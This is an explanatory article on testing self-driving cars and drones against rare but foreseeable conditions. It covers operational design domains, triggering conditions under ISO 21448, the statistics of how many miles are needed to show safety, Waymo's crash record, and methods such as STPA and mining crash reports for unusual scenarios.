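# Testing self-driving cars and drones against rare but possible conditions

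## What is being tested, and what makes a condition rare but possible?

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose traffic or flight situations, stage them and record how an automated vehicle responds. Developers of self-driving cars and autonomous drones rely on it for situations that one vehicle may never encounter but a large fleet almost certainly will, such as a cable above a delivery spot or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

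In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with a shared method for validating them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed technical regulation, which requires virtual, track and real-world tests, as well as a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe.

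### The car, the drone and their limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, without human supervision. According to a legal text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, an assistance system supports a driver who must keep watching the road, while an ADS must manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its conditions. Regulators also use "reasonably foreseeable" to describe conditions that a developer must consider even if they are rare.

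The software repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw signals, and many systems add a detailed map. Perception software turns the signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering and braking commands. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner may pick a path straight through her, even if it passed every test on perfect object lists.

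A drone has a similar loop, but obstacle avoidance is a separate layer added to the autopilot. The autopilot estimates tilt, position and velocity from gyroscopes, accelerometers, a barometer and satellite navigation, then adjusts the motors to hold a route. On its own, it will fly the drone into anything on that route. In the obstacle-avoidance layer, cameras or range sensors map nearby surfaces, and software changes the route or stops the drone. Wind can push the drone off its path, thin cables return very little signal, and a drone stopped in midair continues to drain its battery.

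A self-driving car or drone only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its developer designs it to operate. The international standards body ISO (2022) counts place, time and environment among these conditions, along with the system's own state, such as its speed and sensing range. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, below 20 m/s, without snow. A delivery drone's might be daylight with wind under 10 m/s.

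Pilots and drivers normally judge how to keep a vehicle inside its operational design domain (ODD). Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a driverless system has to make that judgement itself, by refusing some trips and by responding acceptably when an unforeseen event forces it out of its ODD at short notice. Tests run only inside the ODD would not cover that response.

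### Two questions and four places to ask them

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether the system is safe enough for its intended use, and ISO defines it as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. For example, if a car is required to begin braking within 0.5 s of a pedestrian becoming visible, engineers can verify this with a stopwatch. They still need validation to determine whether 0.5 s is fast enough on a street full of parked vans, because a car can meet its whole specification and still fail there.

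Engineers can ask either question in several environments:

- In software simulation, the driving or flight software runs against a computer model of the world.
- With hardware in the loop, the actual onboard computer runs in a laboratory while a simulator supplies its inputs, which exposes timing and interface problems.
- On a test track, or at a closed flying site, the whole vehicle meets dummies, props and hired drivers.
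- On a public road or in open air, it meets whatever is there.

Going down that list, testers have less control but the tests are more realistic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks simulation as the most controllable setting and public roads as the least. Simon Burton, then a safety director at the supplier Bosch, argued in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that simulation and component tests suit cases that are rare or too dangerous to stage, while real-world tests are better at finding frequent problems and those that emerge only when all the components run together. He added that simulation is weaker against conditions nobody has identified. Low sun, for example, can cause a failure in a simulator only if someone has included it.

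### A pedestrian behind a van

Take a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h, or 30 mph) along a street with parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 18 m ahead. The car takes 0.5 s to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance it needs is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 6.7 + 12.8 ≈ 19.5 m.

It has 18 m. The reaction uses up 6.7 m of that and leaves 11.3 m for braking, so the speed on reaching the pedestrian is

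√(*v*² − 2*a* × 11.3) = √(179.6 − 158.2) ≈ 4.6 m/s.

Small changes can greatly affect the outcome. At 12.7 m/s the same car stops just short of the pedestrian. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it hits her at about 8.2 m/s. Her speed matters too. The car covers the 18 m in about 1.75 s, and in that time someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 2.5 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and passes the van with a metre to spare, she would be directly in front of it, but someone running at 2.5 m/s would already be clear of its path.

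To turn this story into tests, engineers describe it at three levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed these levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* because safety experts discuss scenarios in words, while a simulator needs numbers.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of a car." Experts can use it early on, for instance in hazard analysis, which systematically lists the ways a system could cause harm. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range. It may also include how often each value occurs and how the parameters depend on one another. A concrete scenario fixes every value, as the calculation above does, and is the only kind that can run directly as a test. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing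 for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a concrete scenario with pass/fail criteria.

For the pedestrian, the quantities sort out as follows. The ranges are illustrative.

| Quantity | Concrete value | Range in the logical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed as the pedestrian appears | 13.4 m/s | 8–14 m/s |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 18 m | 10–40 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1.4 m/s | 0.5–3 m/s |
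| Gap between van and passing car | 1 m | 0.5–2 m |
| Deceleration that the road surface allows | 7 m/s² | 3–8 m/s² |
| Car's reaction time | 0.5 s | None: the test measures it |

Reaction time differs from the rest because it belongs to the system under test, so a tester who set it to 0.5 s would be assuming part of what the test should measure. The car's speed can be treated either way. A tester can fix it to examine emergency braking alone, or let the ADS choose its own approach speed, so that the test also examines whether the car slows down for the van.

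This is also why "every value fixed" needs qualifying. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that specify whole trajectories from those that specify only attributes. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a test case fixes the car's starting state and the movements of everything around it, and the car's response completes the scenario.

Dividing five ranges into ten steps each gives 100,000 concrete scenarios, even without adding weather, the height of the van or a second pedestrian. Many of these will be trivial, and others will be physically impossible for the vehicle to handle. Li and colleagues complain that many test methods generate impossible scenarios and then count the crash as a defect, which they call false rejection. With the speed fixed at 13.4 m/s, the 18 m case is nearly impossible, since the car would have to react in under 0.4 s to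 stop in time. If the car chose that speed itself, the crash is better evidence of how well it drives.

### What people mean by "edge case"

In the pedestrian example, parked vans, people crossing and cars travelling at 48 km/h are all common, and the danger comes from their coinciding at a particular distance. Many engineers would still call it an edge case, a term that covers at least four different things.

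One kind of rare condition is a single unusual event. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of somebody walking down the street with a disco ball. The object itself causes the difficulty, so a test needs a model of it.

An unusual combination of ordinary factors, like the pedestrian and the van, is often called a corner case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, found no unified definition of "edge case" but reports one proposal in which an edge case pushes one parameter to its boundary, while a corner case combines normal parameters into a rare situation. The distinction is useful for testing because varying one parameter at a time will find a boundary but can miss a combination.

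A condition at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) need not be rare. If a drone's wind limit is 10 m/s, winds of 9.5 m/s may occur every week. Tests need to check whether the drone maintains its performance right up to the limit and whether it detects when the wind exceeds it.

Then there is the situation nobody foresaw. It may be quite common by the time it matters: the same survey points out that electric scooters were new to the driving environment when they first appeared, without necessarily being rare. *Unforeseen* describes the state of the developer's knowledge, so the label can expire. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) builds this into its definition by comparing a new observation with the training data already collected. Once developers add an example to the data, that example is no longer a corner case. (It does not follow that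 the retrained system handles it well.)

Whether a condition counts as rare also depends on the number of vehicles considered. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, reports a definition of a rare situation as one that is missing from the design documents but occurs often enough across a fully deployed fleet to be a problem. If a situation arises once in 10 million km, a single car driving 15,000 km a year would take more than 600 years on average to meet it, while a fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it about 150 times a year.

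### When nothing is broken

Suppose the car takes 0.9 s to react instead of 0.5 s, so that it hits the pedestrian at 9.8 m/s. The cause could be a fault, such as a corroded connector or a software error that stalled the braking computer. ISO 26262, the older of two complementary standards for road vehicles, covers hazards from such malfunctions under the name functional safety. Koopman and Widen note that the standard is based on the assumption that a system that perfectly implements its design will be safe.

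The other explanation is that every part worked as built. The sun was low behind the pedestrian, the camera image had little contrast, and the perception software needed another 0.4 s to detect her. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, covers cases like this. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a system behave dangerously even though nothing in it is broken.

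A triggering condition causes harm by activating an existing weakness in the system. ISO calls this weakness a functional insufficiency and recognises two types. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's poor contrast against the sun. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the requirements, such as a rule that lets the car pass a van at 13.4 m/s without allowing for someone behind it. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), these weaknesses can occur in the sensing, planning or acting part of the system. Verification is unlikely to reveal a bad requirement, because a car that follows the requirement passes the test.

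ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they call for different countermeasures. For example, replacing a camera with an identical one solves the problem if the camera is broken, but not if it is blinded by the sun.

A triggering condition can also have several parts. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) defines it as a combination of scenario conditions. In this case, the sun matters only if the car is heading towards it. Harm also requires somebody in the road, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) accordingly describes a test scenario as the triggering condition together with the operational situation.

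Low sun and a pedestrian stepping into the road may not be independent. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence. Suppose the sun is low for 5% of driving time, but 15% of the occasions when a pedestrian steps out happen during it, because children walk to school on winter mornings. Multiplying the two overall rates would then understate how often the conditions occur together by a factor of three.

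SOTIF sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Known, harmless scenarios need little further work. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer evaluates the risk and modifies the system until the risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest, since nobody can list them. The developer has to search for them and then use statistical testing to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The fourth area contains unknown, harmless scenarios.

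Diagrams of these areas are easy to misread because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. Clearing a thousand harmless variants of the pedestrian scenario might therefore do less for safety than finding one hazardous variant. Late braking into low sun stays in the unknown hazardous area until someone adds the sun's angle to the list of parameters or a car encounters it on the road.

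## Why is test driving alone not enough?

The most direct way to find out how safely a car drives itself is to send it into ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong. Testers don't have to guess which conditions matter, because low sun and parked vans turn up as often as they normally do. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) treats such driving as random sampling, so the car's crash rate in the test is a fair estimate of its crash rate in service. However, driving enough miles to get this estimate is difficult.

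### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. Let *r* be the human rate per mile. A car with that rate gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* independent miles with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the developer needs a run so long that a car as bad as *r* would complete it with probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C* gives

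*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*.

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, self-driving cars must cover about three times the average distance between deaths in human driving without a single death, because −ln(0.05) is close to 3. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a required distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

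This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also yields only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of events and (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock give these totals:

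| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

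If the cars really are 20% safer, 5 billion miles of driving give only a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and an 80% chance requires 11 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's requirement as 5 billion miles, which is the figure for a 50% chance.

That paper also objects that RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and it hardly affects the figure of 11 billion, which involves about 99 deaths. But it is right for large improvements in safety. For cars that are 90% safer, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, which is impossible because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

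All these totals assume that the developer knows nothing about its cars beforehand. Zhao and colleagues point to Bayesian methods, which combine road miles with earlier evidence and can sometimes give enough confidence with less driving. The saving is only as reliable as the earlier evidence, which comes mostly from other kinds of test when the driving system is new.

### What the largest fleet's record can settle

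When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars and had logged 1.3 million test miles. That project became the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo reports on its Safety Impact data hub that it had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (with no human driver) through June 2026.

Outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for most other fleets. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, makes companies report crashes under a standing order but does not ask for their mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that as of December 2025 only one company, Waymo, had published enough data for rigorous analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports by comparing the mix of crash types instead, but the mix does not show how often a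 fleet crashes.

Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from the federal reports, with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and official mileage in the same counties. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the benchmark's injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault.

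| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals treat the benchmark as exact and use crash counts of roughly 183, 80 and 3, worked back from Waymo's rounded results. They account only for chance, and the choice of benchmark is a separate source of error. The allowance for unreported injuries matters fairly little, because the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it.

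The older, peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87–99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76–98%). No type of crash was significantly more frequent than the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises an earlier paper by the same group, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The estimate has changed little since then, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

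Waymo employees wrote these papers, but Waymo publishes the underlying crash lists and mileage, so anyone can redo the calculations. Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison addresses the objection that the crash benchmark includes people in old cars. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, and researchers can't exclude them using the available mileage data.

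The record is therefore strong enough to show a large improvement over average drivers in injuries and airbag deployments on these cities' surface streets. It doesn't yet settle the comparison for some smaller categories of crash. For example, Waymo counts 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where the benchmark predicts 13, and chance could easily produce that gap.

Test driving has also not settled whether self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical test of deaths and reports them only within wider categories. Scanlon and colleagues report a US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which lowers the distance a fleet must drive without a death to pass a test at 95% confidence to 250 million miles. Waymo has driven further than that, but at the national rate only about three deaths would be expected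 over its mileage, so a fleet would just pass the test with no deaths and fail it with one. The national rate also includes rural highways and motorcycles, which makes it a poor standard for driving on city streets at moderate speeds.

More driving may change this fairly soon. After 525 million miles, a fleet could pass the same test with up to two deaths, and a fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the national rate would have about an 87% chance of passing. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would reach 525 million miles in 2027. Kalra and Paddock called such distances impossible for a test fleet to drive before release, which is still true, but Waymo is driving them after release, with paying passengers.

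### New software and new cities

The zero-failure formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues say this assumption may not hold because software is updated and environments change. Developers keep changing the driving software, so test results from an earlier version may only partly apply to the current one.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' emergency-braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the service has performed so far, but the pooled miles are weaker evidence about the next release, because an update meant to fix one behaviour can make another worse.

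Suppose a developer discarded its old driving record at each update, and each release drove 4 million miles a week for eight weeks. Over those 32 million miles, Waymo's benchmark would predict about 120 injury crashes and 7 serious ones, enough to detect a large improvement in either. But given the 2024 national death rate, a release would have to drive at that pace for more than a year without a death before the developer could conclude anything about its death rate.

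Even injury counts reveal a problem only after more people have been hurt. At Waymo's current rate, a week's 4 million miles produce between two and three injury crashes. A software release that doubled the rate would produce about five in its first week. But roughly 13% of normal weeks have five or more by chance, so engineers could not tell from that count alone that the rate had changed.

Moving to another city raises a similar problem. Waymo's benchmarks put human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction in crashes compared with human drivers also varies, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles. The mix of streets can change within one city too. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove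 mostly in busier districts, where the human crash rate was over 30% above that average.

When a self-driving fleet starts in a new city, it has driven very few miles there. In June 2026 Waymo reported no serious or fatal crashes in Atlanta, where typical drivers would be expected to have had roughly 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would still have had about a 30% chance of having none.

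Test driving can miss some conditions altogether. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no city that gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance. A good record in Phoenix is some evidence that the same software will yield to pedestrians in Boston, but hardly any evidence of how it will handle black ice.

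A company also cannot use another company's driving record to show that its own cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared fleets in San Francisco and found that driverless cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor there, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Each company had driven about a million driverless miles or fewer, which was too few to compare rare outcomes.

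### If rare hazards are many and different

Test driving also lets engineers fix the problems they find. How much safer that makes the car depends on how many kinds of hazard remain and how often each occurs. Safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that rare hazards may have a heavy tail, meaning that there may be so many different kinds that they add up to a serious risk even though each one almost never occurs.

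Two cars can have the same incident rate in test driving even if one has far more kinds of hazard that it cannot handle. Suppose one car cannot handle 100 kinds of hazard and meets each kind once per million miles on average. Another cannot handle 100,000 kinds and meets each once per billion miles. Both have an incident about once every 10,000 miles, or about 1,000 incidents over 10 million test miles.

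The first car encounters each kind of hazard about ten times, so engineers who fix everything they have seen will have fixed nearly all of the hazards. For the second car, almost every incident is the first of its kind. Fixing the causes of all these incidents removes about 1% of the hazards, and the repaired car still gets into trouble about once every 10,000 miles. Removing half the hazards would take almost 700 million miles of driving.

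Nobody knows which car is closer to reality. Ordinary software offers some precedent for the second. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs," each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. But they cite it to argue that fixing many such bugs may do less for safety than fixing a few that each cause a failure every five years. Road miles also tend to expose the more frequent bugs first. The number of faults can therefore have a heavy tail even if the risk does not.

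Crash reports so far also give some reason to worry about ordinary driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. But many of the reported crashes are minor. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. The rare crashes that kill people may have different causes from these common, minor ones, and too few deaths have occurred to compare the two.

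### The curse of rarity

Even a single, well-understood hazard causes difficulty if it is rare enough. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean the scarcity of safety-critical events among the enormous number of variables that describe a traffic situation. In a 2022 preprint, they called this scarcity the root cause of the safety challenge for autonomous vehicles. They relate it to the more familiar "long-tail challenge," the need to handle a seemingly endless list of unlikely situations.

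Rare events are hard to train for as well as to test for. Developers train a neural network by showing it examples in batches and adjusting it slightly after each batch. If an event occurs in one of every million short clips of recorded driving, and each batch holds 1,000 randomly chosen clips, about 999 of every 1,000 batches will not contain the event. Nearly every adjustment will therefore improve the network's handling of ordinary traffic. The network can have a very low average error and still have learned almost nothing about the rare event.

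A tester working from the same recordings has the same shortage of examples. Ten million clips contain about ten examples of the event, so an estimate of how often it occurs has a relative standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. An estimate of how often the car *fails* in it is even less precise, since the car may handle most of the ten. The ten will also differ in speed, lighting, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so handling them well is weak evidence about how the car would handle other combinations.

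When developers halve a car's failure rate, they also halve the number of failures they can learn from per mile. Kalra and Paddock noted that this makes better cars harder to assess. Simulating the same natural traffic does not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues consider simply accumulating miles impractical even on a computer, so they make dangerous encounters more frequent and correct for this afterwards by importance sampling.

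### Learning after the fact

The best argument for test driving is that a large enough fleet does encounter rare events. Waymo says that at millions of miles a week, events such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light "happen regularly." It adds that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars handled these events badly. Its pedestrian results support this, with 7 crashes with a reported injury compared to the 93 expected from the human benchmark.

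A large fleet can encounter some rare hazards through ordinary driving. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will, on average, meet an event that occurs once in 100 million miles about twice a year. It will meet an event that occurs once in a billion miles only about once every five years.

A fleet encounters a rare event after its developer has put the cars on the road, so people nearby are exposed to whatever the software does. If a car fails, the developer learns about the hazard from a crash, and every car running the same software has the same weakness until an update or recall reaches it. Test driving with a safety driver reduces this exposure but covers far fewer miles.

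Delaying the release of self-driving cars also puts people at risk, since human drivers keep crashing in the meantime. Waymo cites separate RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument depends on having some reason, before release, to believe that the cars are at least slightly safer. Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation and does not claim that its mileage provides this reason. It decides whether a release is ready through a safety case, which also draws on other tests.

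Kalra and Paddock reached a similar position in 2016. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the test method, and recommended limited pilot services along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. They also wanted developers to supplement road miles with simulation, accelerated testing and staged scenarios, so that they could test cars against some rare hazards before the public faced them.

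## Where do unlikely but plausible scenarios come from?

Engineers can find unlikely but plausible scenarios by working backwards from a possible harm to its causes, searching records of crashes and near misses, systematically combining ordinary conditions, or using machine-learning models to generate situations that nobody has recorded. Each method misses hazards that another may find, and some also produce scenarios too far-fetched to be worth testing.

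### Reasoning backwards from harm

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis in which analysts model a vehicle as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could happen.

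Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a driverless car near pedestrians and added a fifth step, in which analysts look for triggering conditions. For the pedestrian behind the van, the analysis could run like this:

1. The loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is that the car comes too close to a pedestrian. One behaviour that would cause this is failing to stop for someone in the car's lane.
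2. In the control structure, perception software sends a list of objects to the planner, the planner sends a path to the motion controller, and the motion controller sends commands to the brakes.
3. Analysts check each command for four kinds of error, which *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists. A brake command can be missing. It can come when it should not, for instance with an empty road ahead and a truck close behind. It can come too early or too late, and it can last too long or end too soon. The unsafe control action here is that the motion controller commands braking too late as a pedestrian steps into the lane.
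4. One loss scenario behind the late command is that the perception software reported the pedestrian late, so the planner kept to its original path.
5. Low sun shining into the camera is a triggering condition that could delay the report. The functional insufficiency is that the perception system copes poorly with glare.

Engineers can test the effect of a low sun by running the same scenario twice, once with the sun high and once with it just above the horizon behind the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian appears 22 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s, on a road that allows braking at 7 m/s². Braking takes 12.8 m, which leaves the car up to 0.68 s to react. A car that normally reacts in 0.5 s stops in time in the first run. If glare raises its reaction time to 0.9 s, it hits the pedestrian at about 6.4 m/s in the second. Only the sun's position differs between the runs, so it is the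 likely cause of the collision.

In their full analysis, the Braunschweig team derived 14 unsafe control actions from one hazard and two dangerous behaviours. They set aside two that involved errors by a remote human driver, and the other 12 produced 103 loss scenarios. Of these, 55 could involve a triggering condition, while the rest mainly concerned broken hardware or communication faults, which belong to functional safety. The team then linked the 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions applied to more than 40 loss scenarios, and some loss scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers.

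Software can do part of the work of finding these scenarios. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes a method that combines the variables a controller tracks and works out which combinations make a command unsafe. For example, a train door controller's "close" command is unsafe when the train is stopped at the platform with the door open and someone in the doorway.

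STPA can identify conditions that no car has met, and engineers can use it before they have built anything. But it starts from hazards that the analysts already know. Graubohm and colleagues point out that if the analysts forget a dangerous behaviour, such as swerving towards someone on the pavement, they will also miss every unsafe control action that could cause it. The team found no adequate way to check how thorough an analysis is. Their 18 conditions were also examples rather than a complete list. They included a single entry for rainfall, whereas ISO 21448 distinguishes rain, sleet and hail.

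### Filling in the rest of the street

A loss scenario contains little beyond the hazard itself, so engineers still have to describe the rest of the street. The German research project PEGASUS used a model with six layers to do this for highways. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, extended it to cities. The pedestrian example fits into their layers as follows:

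| Layer | What it contains | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, surface material, markings, signs | A straight asphalt street with a parking lane |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps, guardrails | Houses and a row of trees |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadworks, covered markings, fallen trees | Soil covering part of the lane marking |
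| 4. Dynamic objects | Anything that moves or could move | The car, the parked van, the pedestrian |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, road wetness | Low sun and a wet road |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic-light states, radio messages, network coverage | A warning from another vehicle, or none |

Some objects change layers. A tree belongs to layer 2 while standing, layer 4 while falling, and layer 3 once it lies across the road. Older papers also assign contents to the layers differently. In the original PEGASUS version, layer 2 held traffic infrastructure, according to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021).

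The model is a good checklist for things engineers tend to leave out, such as road wetness or a missing radio message, but it does not show which combinations are dangerous. For example, no layer records that the van hides the pedestrian, because this depends on where the observer is. Engineers have to work it out from the positions in layer 4, so someone who fills in the table row by row could describe the whole street and miss why it is dangerous.

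Engineers can find new hazards by attaching words to the entries in such a checklist. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, pairs the elements of a road environment with many dozens of "guidewords" such as *unsecured*, *malfunctioning*, *illegal* and *exploding*. He found video of an exploding manhole, even though the combination sounds absurd. His catalogue contains more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over a thousand public recordings. He recommends using the method before STPA, which can then show how each condition might lead to an unsafe command.

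### Searching the records

Scenarios taken from records are known to be possible because they have already happened. Crash reports are the easiest records to obtain. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes from the US federal reports in which an automated driving system (ADS) was driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

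Most of these reports include a short narrative, but reading thousands of narratives by hand is slow. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* (2026), Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz of the University of California used language models in two ways to find edge cases in the federal reports. One method applied the models directly to the narratives to flag high-risk words and phrases and find narratives unlike the rest. The other used the models to convert each narrative into structured variables, then grouped similar crashes with a clustering algorithm so that small, unusual groups stood out. The project's plan, on a page from UC ITS, the university's transport research institute, distinguishes rare crashes ("strong" edge cases) from complex ones ("weak" edge cases) and includes a manual review of the narratives.

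The edge cases more often involved strange behaviour by the other party, people outside motor vehicles, something abnormal about the road, or the ADS disengaging, all of which are useful directions for new tests. But part of this pattern may come from the method. If a word like "pedestrian" counts as high-risk, the flagged narratives will contain more pedestrians. The study also measures what is unusual among *reported crashes*, so a common type of crash that begins with a very rare event could look ordinary.

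Crash reports lack details that a simulator needs, too. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to examine 970 California reports. On their measure of how well reports capture a scenario, the reports scored 0.97 for coarse structure but only 0.48 for the fine detail of the interaction. A report may record that a pedestrian came from behind a van but not the distance at which she became visible. In the braking calculation, a few metres determine whether the car stops, so whoever reconstructs the crash has to supply that distance.

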